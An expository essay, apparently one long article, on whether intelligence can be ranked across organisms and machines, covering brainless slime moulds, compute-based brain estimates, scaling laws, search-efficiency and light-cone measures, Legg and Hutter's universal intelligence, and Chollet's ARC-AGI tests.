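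Barton and Barrett, in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, reject the search for a best measure. They compare it to arguing over whether engine size or the number of cylinders is the better guide to how an engine works. Either might correlate with acceleration, but neither explains why a plane's engine differs from a car's. They add that acceleration is at least a real, directly measurable property, whereas intelligence is an abstraction built around human abilities. Their objection goes a little too far for primates, whose brain size does predict scores on several kinds of test. It applies better to comparing a macaque with a giraffe, which have the same number of cortical neurons but very different bodies and lives.

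### How information flows

Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, compare nervous systems by the routes that information takes through them. They describe five types:

- **Decentralized:** a hydra or jellyfish has a net of nerves and no brain, and its sensors and muscles interact locally.
- **Centralized:** a flatworm has a simple brain that turns sensory input into commands, mostly in one direction.
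- **Recurrent:** in an insect, later stages of processing feed back into earlier ones. A signal can therefore stay active after its cause has gone, which lets the insect learn links between events separated in time.
- **Laminated:** vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses have several interacting loops that can work on the same information in parallel.
- **Reflective:** humans can also represent the flow of information and change it to suit a task.

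Barron and colleagues call the changes "cumulative but not progressive", so they don't form a ladder with people at the top. Each change builds on earlier ones and makes new abilities possible, but it also has drawbacks. A centralized system is more vulnerable to damage than a nerve net, and a recurrent one needs more training. Honeybees find their way around after a few short learning flights, and more flexibility would do little for such a small, short-lived animal. Species on either side of a transition may have similar abilities, because the new structure affects what can evolve later rather than what the animal can do at once. The scheme therefore doesn't rank a bee against a goldfish, and it gives goldfish, ravens and octopuses the same label.

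Computers are hard to place in this scheme. Barron and colleagues observe that an ordinary computer can already modify its own program, which is what "reflection" means in computer science. It would then share a feature with the human brain that ravens lack. A typical language model passes information forward through its layers, as a centralized system does, but it also feeds each word it produces back in as input, which is a kind of loop. *Five steps to a world of intelligent life*, Science in Public's press release about the research, suggests that AI is still far from joining the list.

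### Computers on the same chart

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with animals by processing speed. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the job of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement before signals reach the brain. The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second. His chart of computing power per $1,000 had animals marked up the side, including a lizard, a mouse and a monkey, with humans at the top.

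Moravec's chart has the same problems as ranking by brain size, because he placed the animals by scaling up from the retina rather than by testing what they could do. By the same method, matching a minke whale would take nearly twice as much computing power as matching a person.

Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach the human level of processing power in the 2020s, and he was about right. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 at about $1,600, can do roughly 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second. His forecast of abilities was less accurate. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he expected robots to resemble lizards in intelligence by about 2010, mice by 2020, monkeys by 2030 and humans by 2040. But abilities arrived in a different order. Language models were writing essays and software in the early 2020s without first matching the abilities of a mouse.

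Joseph Carlsmith made a more careful estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. One of his methods starts with the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or connections between neurons, in a human brain. If each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and each signal takes 1 to 100 calculations to reproduce, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second. After comparing this with other methods, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ calculations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. He gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

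Carlsmith stressed that the computer would also need the right software, which might be very hard to create. His figure is an estimate of how much hardware would be enough with that software. A computer running at that speed doesn't necessarily have human abilities, since it could be used only to forecast the weather.

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used such figures in 2020 to forecast when AI might have an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She used several biological "anchors" to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then estimated when somebody could afford it. One anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up: 10¹⁵ calculations per second for about a billion seconds (32 years) comes to 10²⁴. Another is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, which she put at about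 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to estimates in between, based on training a neural network that uses roughly as much computation as a brain. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. That is 20 times the childhood anchor, yet GPT-4 did not change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This counts against treating that anchor as sufficient, though Cotra had given it little weight. The gap between her lowest and highest estimates, a factor of 10¹⁷, is a bigger problem for ranking minds by computation. It comes largely from the unsettled question of whether an animal's "training" is its own lifetime or the evolution that shaped its brain. Anyone ranking minds this way has to choose one answer, whereas a forecaster can spread the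 uncertainty across several.

### Is intelligence the logarithm of resources?

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", meaning mainly computation and data. On this view, going from 10 to 100 units of resources adds as much intelligence as going from 100 to 1,000.

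Altman cites scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of training many models of different sizes. They predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that, when other factors don't get in the way, loss is roughly proportional to

*C*^(−0.05)

where *C* is the computation used in training. Every tenfold increase in computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. A loss of 3 would fall to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. The steps shrink from 0.33 to 0.29 to 0.26, whereas a strict logarithmic law would keep them equal. Over a few steps the difference is small enough for Altman's "roughly" to cover it.

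Converting a model's loss into a measure of its intelligence requires a choice of scale. If intelligence is minus the logarithm of the loss, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount, and Altman's law holds exactly. If it is one divided by the loss, each tenfold increase adds more than the last. Both scales put the models in the same order. The experiments support the claim that more resources produce better predictions, but without a reason to prefer one scale, they can't show that intelligence grows logarithmically.

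Altman also writes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the price per token (a short piece of text) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Some of the drop may come from cheaper hardware or lower profit margins. But to the extent that it comes from better methods, two models can use the same resources and differ in ability, so the law describes only models built in similar ways. He expects future software agents to be "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others", which a single number for intelligence would hide.

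Scaling laws are very useful within a family of models that share a design and similar training data. A developer can train small models, fit a curve to their losses and predict the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. Some legislation also uses training computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny, which requires no comparison with brains. But a bee doesn't predict text, so it has no loss to plot on the curve. Putting its neuron count or estimated calculations per second into a formula fitted to language models would assume that the same relationship holds for both. To check that assumption, researchers would need a task that both a bee and a machine can attempt, such as telling images apart.

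## What can organisms without brains do, and can it be scored?

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has neither eyes nor neurons, so testing whether it can tell images apart would be useless. Its one cell contains millions of nuclei and can spread over 900 square centimetres. It crawls at up to 5 cm an hour in search of bacteria and yeast. It has become a favourite subject of basal cognition, the research programme that looks for learning, memory and decision-making in cells and other organisms without brains. Reid (2023) reviews its abilities in *Thoughts from the forest floor*.

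### Mazes and railway maps

The best-known experiment is in *Intelligence* (2000), a paper by Nakagaki and colleagues. They cut a maze out of plastic film, laid it on agar gel and placed pieces of Physarum throughout the corridors. The pieces merged into one cell that filled the maze but avoided the dry plastic. The researchers then put food at two points, with four possible routes between them. The cell withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes until a single tube remained along the shortest route.

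A rat in a maze has to explore it, but this slime mould started out in every corridor and only had to prune. The pruning depends on how fluid flows through the cell, which is a network of tubes. The tubes contract rhythmically and push fluid back and forth every few minutes. Near food the contractions speed up and the cell softens, so more fluid flows that way. Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, describe the flow *Q* through one tube with a standard formula from physics:

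*Q* = π*R*⁴(*p*₁ − *p*₂) / (8*μL*)

Here *R* is the tube's radius, *L* its length, *p*₁ − *p*₂ the pressure difference between its ends and *μ* the fluid's viscosity (thickness). If two equally wide tubes connect the same two points and one is twice as long, it carries half as much flow as the other. Tubes widen when their flow is strong and shrink when it is weak. Because flow depends on the fourth power of the radius, a tube that loses a tenth of its radius loses about a third of its flow, so it shrinks further. The shortest route therefore outlasts the others, although no part of the cell compares them.

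The same process can produce a whole network. In *Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design* (2010), Tero, Takagi and colleagues put a slime mould at the position of Tokyo and food at the positions of 36 surrounding cities, according to Scientific American's *Slime mold validates efficiency of Tokyo rail network*. Within about 26 hours the cell had connected the food with a network comparable to the real railway in total length, efficiency and resistance to broken links. The match was closer when the researchers added barriers to represent the terrain. They also wrote a computer model in which faster flow widens a tube, and they could adjust it to make the network more efficient or more robust.

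Physarum does less well on harder mazes. Reid and a colleague tested it on one with more than 32,000 routes, and it often settled on a path that was longer than necessary. When they changed the shape of the maze, the cell often withdrew completely and grew back, and this time it always found a shortest path. Ant colonies tested on the same maze are more likely to converge quickly on the best route, but they adapt less well when the maze changes. So even on one maze, whether ants or slime mould rank higher depends on whether the tester cares more about speed or flexibility.

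Some of Physarum's choices resemble those of animals. In one experiment, it could extend into two strips of gel that held different amounts of food, and the researchers compared its behaviour with ten possible rules. The rule that fit best was to explore each strip in proportion to the rewards already found there, which is far simpler than the optimal rule but works nearly as well. Physarum also makes a mistake that people make. When it has no preference between two options, adding a third, worse option can make it prefer one of the original two. Researchers have usually explained such irrational choices in terms of particular brain regions or dopamine, but Physarum has no brain, so those explanations must be incomplete.

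### Learning to cross a bitter bridge

None of these results requires learning, and nobody in the maze studies tested whether a slime mould improves when it repeats a maze. The simplest form of learning is habituation, in which a response weakens when an unimportant stimulus is repeated. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, looked for it in 410 slime moulds. Once a day, each had to cross a short gel bridge to reach food. The bridge was plain for 200 of them, contained quinine for 140 and contained caffeine for 70. Slime moulds avoid both substances.

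On the first day, slime moulds took about an hour to cross a plain bridge. Those given a bridge with quinine waited two and a half hours before entering it, then took four hours to cross in a thin thread. After five days of training, they crossed about twice as fast and spread more widely. Dulled senses could also explain this change, so on the sixth day the researchers gave caffeine to some of the slime moulds trained on quinine, and quinine to some of those trained on caffeine. Both groups avoided the new substance as strongly as untrained slime moulds did. After two days of plain bridges, the avoidance of quinine had fully returned and the avoidance of caffeine had partly returned.

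Yoneoka and Takamatsu (2023), in *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network*, repeated the quinine test with a much weaker dose and clearly confirmed only part of the result. The trained slime moulds covered more of the bridge each day, but their speed rose significantly only after the researchers divided it by the speed of untrained ones on the same day. The researchers then cut the tube networks of some trained slime moulds into three parts and let them heal. These slime moulds crossed more slowly and spread less than trained ones with intact networks, so some of the memory may be in the layout of the tubes.

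Another part may be the repellent itself. Researchers who trained slime moulds with salt found that the cells absorbed it and carried it around in their fluid. But in a later experiment, slime moulds avoided salt more after repeated exposure, the opposite of habituation. The experimenters suggest that more salt had built up in their cells.

Nishi and colleagues reproduced the quinine results with a model of only three equations. The modelled cell advances at a speed proportional to the pressure difference between its front and rear. Quinine changes the front pressure directly. It affects the rear indirectly, through a chemical that diffuses between the two parts, so the rear pressure still reflects the exposure the next day. This is enough to make crossing times fall during training and recover afterwards. A sea slug also habituates, but mainly because connections between its neurons weaken,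 so here too the same score can come from different mechanisms.

### The dispute over basal cognition

Associative learning, as when Pavlov's dogs linked a bell with food, is a more demanding test. In 2021 Loy and colleagues reviewed the evidence for it in single cells and argued that this evidence was limited and had at least partly failed to replicate. According to Reid, only one published study claims associative learning in the slime mould Physarum. The researchers paired food with cold, and the trained slime moulds then moved towards the cold while untrained ones avoided it. But the trained ones might only have got used to the cold, and the researchers conceded that simpler explanations were possible.

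Whether *Paramecium*, a single-celled swimmer, can learn has been disputed for longer. In the 1950s Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria into a dish. More and more cells clung to it, and they still clung when she finally used a clean wire. Critics replied that bacteria had come off into the water and attracted the cells to that spot. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* recounts that other researchers got the same result, but that it disappeared if they stirred the water before the last test. Stray bacteria would explain this, although stirring might also have erased a memory. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, think the criticisms of Gelber are open to reinterpretation and the question deserves another look.

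More recent studies haven't settled whether organisms without brains can learn by association. De la Fuente and colleagues paired an electric field with a chemical that attracts amoebas. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (2019), they report that the cells' later movement was consistent with associative learning and that the effect lasted 44 minutes on average. In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (2020), Markel reports failing to replicate a 2016 finding of associative learning in pea plants. The original researchers, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, objected in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020) that Markel's procedure was unsuitable. Badly chosen conditions, which had hidden abilities in pigeons and goldfish, may have created the appearance of one here. Reid also suspects that other attempts have failed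 and gone unpublished, so Loy's caution about associative learning seems justified. These doubts weaken the evidence for habituation less.

Fred Adams would object even if every experiment replicated. He thinks researchers use words such as "learning" and "memory" so loosely that they no longer refer to what psychologists study. He also thinks cells lack the internal representations that his definition of cognition requires.

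Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, reply with an experiment on planarian flatworms, which can regrow a head. A brief drug treatment changes the pattern of voltages across a worm's body, but the worm still looks normal, with one head. If someone later cuts the worm, the middle piece grows two heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin regard the voltage pattern as a stored representation of how many heads the worm should have, since it doesn't record how many the worm has now. The experiment shows that the body stores a target separately from its present state. But a thermostat also stores a target separately from the room's present temperature, and Adams would not count that as thought.

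The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects that such comparisons ignore evolutionary history. Bat wings and fly wings both produce flight, but they evolved separately, so biologists don't treat them as the same trait. Similarly, one mathematical model of feedback might fit both a bacterium and a mouse without showing that they share a cognitive capacity.

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims partly agree. They want researchers to establish whether a shared ability came from a common ancestor or evolved more than once. But they also point to the mistaken scepticism of the biologist Ernst Mayr, who called it "quite futile" to look for shared genes in distantly related animals. In the 1980s researchers found that genes helping to lay out a fly's body from head to tail also exist in many other animal groups. This discovery raised the question of why animals with such similar genes look so different. Fábregas-Tejeda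 and Sims expect research on cells to lead to similar questions.

Chis-Ciure and Levin reply to both philosophers that cognitive terms are justified if they lead to discoveries that other descriptions would have missed. This is a good reason to continue the experiments, but a useful metaphor can also lead to discoveries. Scoring may not require settling the dispute. Researchers could rank cells and animals by problem-solving, whatever their ancestry, if problem-solving had a common unit.

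### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin propose such a unit. They treat intelligence as efficient search and compare each organism with a blind searcher that moves at random through the same problem. The description of the problem, or "problem space", has five parts:

- **States (*S*):** the situations the system can be in, including where it starts and which states count as success.
- **Operators (*O*):** the moves that take it from one state to another, each with a cost.
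- **Constraints (*C*):** the moves that are physically impossible.
- **Evaluation (*E*):** how good or bad each state is for the system.
- **Horizon (*H*):** how many steps ahead the system can look.

The score is then

*K* = log₁₀(*τ*_blind / *τ*_agent)

where *τ*_blind is the average cost of reaching the goal by blind search and *τ*_agent is the organism's average cost. A system that does no better than chance has a *K* of 0, and each extra point means that it is ten times as efficient. When a search has independent stages, their *K*s add up.

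The first worked case is *Dictyostelium*, a microscopic amoeba that crawls towards a chemical signal. Its states are positions on its membrane, its operators are the pseudopods (temporary bulges) it pushes out, and the tension of its outer layer limits what it can do. Chis-Ciure and Levin put its horizon at about one step of 0.3 seconds. Neither the horizon nor the evaluation enters the arithmetic. The amoeba has to travel 100 micrometres (µm), about ten times its own length. Cells that wander at random spread at 30–40 µm² per minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds for a blind search. The amoeba takes about 100 seconds, so with the middle value

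*K* = log₁₀(17,500 / 100) ≈ 2.2

Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that another common formula for random walks would halve the blind time and lower *K* by 0.3. The amoeba's own time is also doubtful. They say the amoeba pushes out a 3 µm pseudopod about every 15 seconds. If it advanced one pseudopod at a time, it would need about 500 seconds, and *K* would be 1.5.

The size of the dish matters more. The blind time above is roughly how long a random walker takes to get 100 µm away in any direction, not how long it takes to find food in one particular place. Suppose the food is a spot 20 µm wide in the middle of a round dish 2 mm across. A random walker that starts 100 µm from the centre would take about 23 days on average to find it, which gives the amoeba a *K* of 4.3. In a dish 2 cm across, the random walker would take a hundred times as long and *K* would rise to 6.3, even though the amoeba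 follows the same signal over the same 100 µm in both dishes.

The second case is the planarian flatworm. It has a simple brain, but here the search takes place among the cells of its body. In water with barium chloride, most worms lose their heads within three days. They then grow new heads that tolerate barium, a process that takes 37 days in total. In the new heads, about 2,700 gene transcripts (copies of genes that cells use to make proteins) are more or less abundant than before. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires a change in ten of these genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten from 2,700. If 100,000 stem cells each try one combination every 30 hours, going through them all takes about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm's 37 days are about 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so

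*K* = log₁₀(6 × 10²⁷ / 3.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 21

Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a minimum, because the worm's real options are more numerous. But the calculation also assumes that only one combination works, and no experiment has shown that. If many combinations work, a blind search ends much sooner:

| Share of combinations that work | Average blind search | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| One in 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 |
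| One in a trillion | 34,000 years | 5.5 |
| One in a billion | 34 years | 2.5 |
| One in a million | 12.5 days | −0.5 |

In the last row, the worm does worse than chance. Such large shares are plausible. If only three particular genes have to change and the other seven make no difference, about one combination in 27 million works, and *K* is about 1. The flatworm would then rank below the amoeba. If the blind searcher instead has to choose ten genes from all 138,026 of the worm's known coding sequences and only one combination works, *K* is about 38, although the worm's behaviour is the same in all these cases.

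A simple computer program can also get a high score. Suppose it has to find one name in an alphabetical list of a trillion (10¹²) records. Binary search opens the middle record, discards the half that can't contain the name, and repeats. It needs at most about 40 steps, whereas picking records at random takes a trillion tries on average. Its *K* is log₁₀(10¹² / 40), or 10.4, which puts it between the amoeba and the flatworm. With 10²⁴ records, the same program, only a few lines long, would need 80 steps and score 22, ahead of the flatworm.

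*K* measures how much better than chance a system does on one task, given one description of that task. It can usefully show, for instance, that the amoeba's sensing saves it a lot of wandering. But a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also beats a random walk. Chis-Ciure and Levin define intelligence as reaching a goal despite unforeseen obstacles, which the marble can't do because it would stop in the first dent. A high *K* on an undisturbed task doesn't show whether a system has this flexibility.

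*K* is also little help in ranking. If two strains of amoeba do the same task, the blind time is the same for both and cancels out. The difference between their *K*s then depends only on how long each strain took, so ranking them by time would give the same order. If an amoeba and a flatworm do different tasks, the blind times don't cancel, and the order can depend on the researcher's assumptions about chance.

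Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge this dependence, writing that *K* is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind searcher, and that it requires a well-defined problem space. Their example is a small circuit in the cortex. A random walk could run through its connection strengths, its neurons' firing rates or whole sequences of signals, and each choice would give a different *K*. They see it as a virtue that researchers must state such choices to use *K*. But they also want to place amoebas, flatworms and the vertebrate cortex on one axis, which would require a rule for picking the right problem space for each, and they don't offer one.

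### The cognitive light cone

Levin had earlier proposed a different way to compare systems, based on the size of their goals. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (Levin, 2019) defines a system's "cognitive light cone" as the most distant events, in space and time, that it can measure and try to influence. The term comes from physics, where a light cone marks which events can affect, or be affected by, something at a given place and time. Levin's diagram plots distance on one axis and time on the other, with memory below the present and anticipation above it.

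A tick has a very small cone because it senses only what is next to it and remembers and predicts very little. A dog has a long memory, but Levin thinks it can't care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. People remember for up to a century, plan decades ahead and sometimes try to affect the whole planet. Levin uses "goal" to mean a state that a feedback system works to reach or maintain, so a cell can have one. He intends the scheme to cover AI systems too.

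Physarum would get a small but non-empty cone. When researchers exposed it to cold, dry air three times at one-hour intervals, it slowed down each time, then slowed down again at the fourth hour even though the air hadn't changed. Six hours later, a single cold spell could bring the rhythm back. This suggests it can anticipate about an hour ahead and retain a trace of the rhythm for at least six hours.

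The idea has led to experiments on cancer. Levin argues that electrical signals link the cells of a body into a group with large goals, such as maintaining an organ for decades, and that a cell that loses contact with the others goes back to the small goals of a single cell, such as multiplying and finding food. In tadpoles, changing the voltage of one group of cells made normal pigment cells spread like a cancer. The opposite change prevented tumours that human cancer genes would otherwise have caused. These results are good evidence that electrical signals matter in cancer, but one could accept them without describing cells as having goals.

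Levin calls the light cone "semi-quantitative" and says that it needs much more work before researchers can apply it to animals or AI. Its definition has also changed. In 2019 the cone covered whatever a system tries to influence, but Chis-Ciure and Levin describe it as the scale of the goals that a system can reliably achieve. If two people save for a pension 30 years away and one keeps losing the money, their cones are equally long under the first definition, which doesn't measure skill. Under the second, the unlucky or incompetent saver has a smaller cone, and a tester would have to find out which goals each system reliably achieves.

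With either definition, cones can differ in shape as well as size. If one fits inside another, as the tick's probably does inside the dog's, their order is clear. But one animal might act over a wide area and remember little, while another has a long memory and stays in a small territory. To rank these two animals, we would have to decide how many kilometres count as much as a year. Levin acknowledges that such systems don't fall on a simple line.

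## Can one formula measure the intelligence of any agent?

A mathematical rule could fix the weight of every ability in advance, so nobody would have to decide how to weigh one against another. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a rule in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed psychologists' definitions into one statement, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments, and then turned that statement into a formula.

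### Universal intelligence

In this framework, an agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but a good player would notice biased coins and switch. Rewards can express almost any goal, much as a trainer gets a dog to do a trick with treats.

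The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*L*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment *μ*, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1.
- *L*(*μ*) is the environment's description length: the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it on some chosen computer, the reference machine. A trillion zeros have a short description, because a few instructions can print them. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
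- 2^(−*L*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and an 11-bit environment half of that.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate. Environments with an element of chance count too, provided a computer can work out the odds.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, but the expression 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives those four numbers for *k* = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, an agent that expects simple patterns does better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective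 on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The weights give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it can only play chess. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most about 10⁻³⁰¹ to its total. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. Remembering more of the past and looking ahead also generally raise the score. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where climbing brings no reward, but sliding down on the next turn brings much more than resting at the bottom. A program that considers only its next reward mostly stays at the bottom.

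AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks at the top. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

The formula looks free of human bias because it contains no list of human skills, such as language or tool use, and its weights come from the theory of computation. In principle, an amoeba, a bee and a language model would each get a number on the same scale. Because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, Legg and Hutter didn't assume that people would do well, and they left open whether some machine learning programs would outscore us.

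However, nobody can calculate the score. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. Researchers can use the length of a short program they have found as an estimate, but a shorter one may always exist. AIXI cannot be run for the same reason.

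### Who decides what is simple?

Description length also depends on the reference machine, since a task that takes one instruction on one computer may take a thousand on another. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this dependence can be extreme.

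A small example, adapted from theirs, has two agents and two environments. Agent A always goes left first, and agent B always goes right first. In the environment "left pays", an agent that goes left first gets the full reward of 1 and an agent that goes right first gets nothing, whatever either does later. In "right pays", the rewards are reversed.

A designer can build a reference machine on which the one-bit program 0 produces "left pays". Every other program consists of a 1 followed by an ordinary program, so the machine can still run any program. "Left pays" has a weight of 1/2, and all the other programs share at most 1/2. Agent A therefore scores above 1/2 and agent B below it. Assigning 0 to "right pays" instead reverses their ranking. In Leike and Hutter's version, one such environment has 99.9% of the weight, so an agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on its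 first move.

With a different universal Turing machine, an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible score, and a version of AIXI designed for one machine can score close to zero on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Switching machines changes any description length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. Twenty bits hardly matter in a description a million bits long, but they change its weight by a factor of about a million, because the weights are powers of two. For pure prediction, the choice of machine does limited harm, since a predictor with a bad starting assumption makes only a limited number of extra mistakes before it recovers. An agent may never recover, because its first move can close off all its later options. Leike's doctoral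 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states that AIXI can have no equivalent of the theorem that limits a predictor's mistakes.

Leike and Hutter also show that when two agents behave differently, some computable environment responds to their first differing choice by rewarding the first agent forever and punishing the second. Another environment does the opposite. So no agent dominates another across all computable environments, and the weights given to the environments determine the order of any ranking that covers them all.

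Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the rigged machines in these proofs are artificial. Legg and Hutter expected simple reference machines to agree fairly well about highly intelligent agents, and they may be right. But someone would have to define a simple machine without relying on another machine to measure its simplicity. One attempt was to identify the most natural universal machines by how easily they can simulate each other, but the probabilities this required don't exist. I expect reasonable machines to agree in ranking the table-keeping program above random behaviour. They seem much less likely to agree on how to rank a bee and a language model, which succeed in such different environments.

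### A test for people and a simple program

Researchers can still approximate the formula by sampling environments, as Legg and Veness (2011) did for artificial agents in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a related test to both people and a program.

Each environment had three to nine cells, with actions that moved the player between them. Two characters, Good and Evil, followed a repeating pattern of moves and left positive or negative rewards in the cells they visited. The player could see everything except which character was which. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and random play would average 0. The 20 people, PhD students and staff at a university department, played seven environments with 350 moves in total. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil would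 have given them an advantage. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation.

Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worse when the pattern of moves was more complex, so the scores did partly reflect difficulty.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that their test was probably not general enough, not that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. They added that a test that works for humans and machines separately may fail to place them on one scale. They had simplified the environments and tried 400 combinations of settings to tune Q-learning, while people had to cope with whatever they carried over from one environment to the next. The test also used only seven small puzzles, a tiny sample of all computable environments.

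These are good reasons to distrust the result, but the main reason seems to be that the researchers already knew which of the two was more intelligent, just as Deaner knew that whales weren't cleverer than people. Someone who defined intelligence as universal intelligence could reply that people may be mediocre in abstract environments with no familiar objects, as Legg and Hutter had suggested. The experiment can't settle this, because the disagreement is about what the word "intelligence" should cover.

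### Paying for skill with data

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against measuring intelligence by performance, because developers can raise performance without making a system more intelligent, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying huge amounts of training data. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it.

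Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some details, a system's score on one task is

skill × generalisation difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is an average over a chosen range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has already seen. Suppose that two programs become equally good at a new game of the same difficulty. If one needed 10 units of knowledge and experience and the other needed 1,000, the first scores 100 times as much. Chollet also defines these quantities through description length, so they too are impossible to calculate exactly and depend on a reference machine.

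The two definitions treat efficiency differently. Legg and Hutter give credit for learning quickly from data but not for having a small brain or using little computing power. They write that if a rat had human abilities, we wouldn't consider it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Chollet's denominator also excludes computing power, but it includes the knowledge a system starts with, which Legg and Hutter's formula leaves out.

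Chollet also rejects their goal of a universal measure. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim, climb mountains and do many things that human bodies didn't evolve to do, but can't survive on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding short routes on a flat map, but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. They handle shapes in two dimensions well, struggle with three and can barely manage four. Chollet concludes that an intelligence score is always relative to a particular range of tasks, and that the value of one range over another is "entirely subjective". He chooses the range of tasks that humans can do, which makes sense for building human-like AI but would suit a comparison of a bee with an amoeba poorly.

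### ARC-AGI

Chollet built a test to go with the definition, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count, so education should matter little. Showing only a few examples limits the test-taker's experience with each rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret so that nobody can memorise the answers.

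The best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the secret puzzles. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on another hidden set, using a very large amount of computing power. Earlier that year, LeGris and colleagues found that people averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. By 2026 AI systems had little room left to improve on the test, according to *PotARCin* (2026), which examines whether a system that finds a rule can reuse it in closely related puzzles. ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles, was designed to examine a similar question.

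ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with harder puzzles, all of which people could solve without training. The winning competition entry that year scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% in the 2026 results. It ran without internet access on puzzles Chen had not seen.

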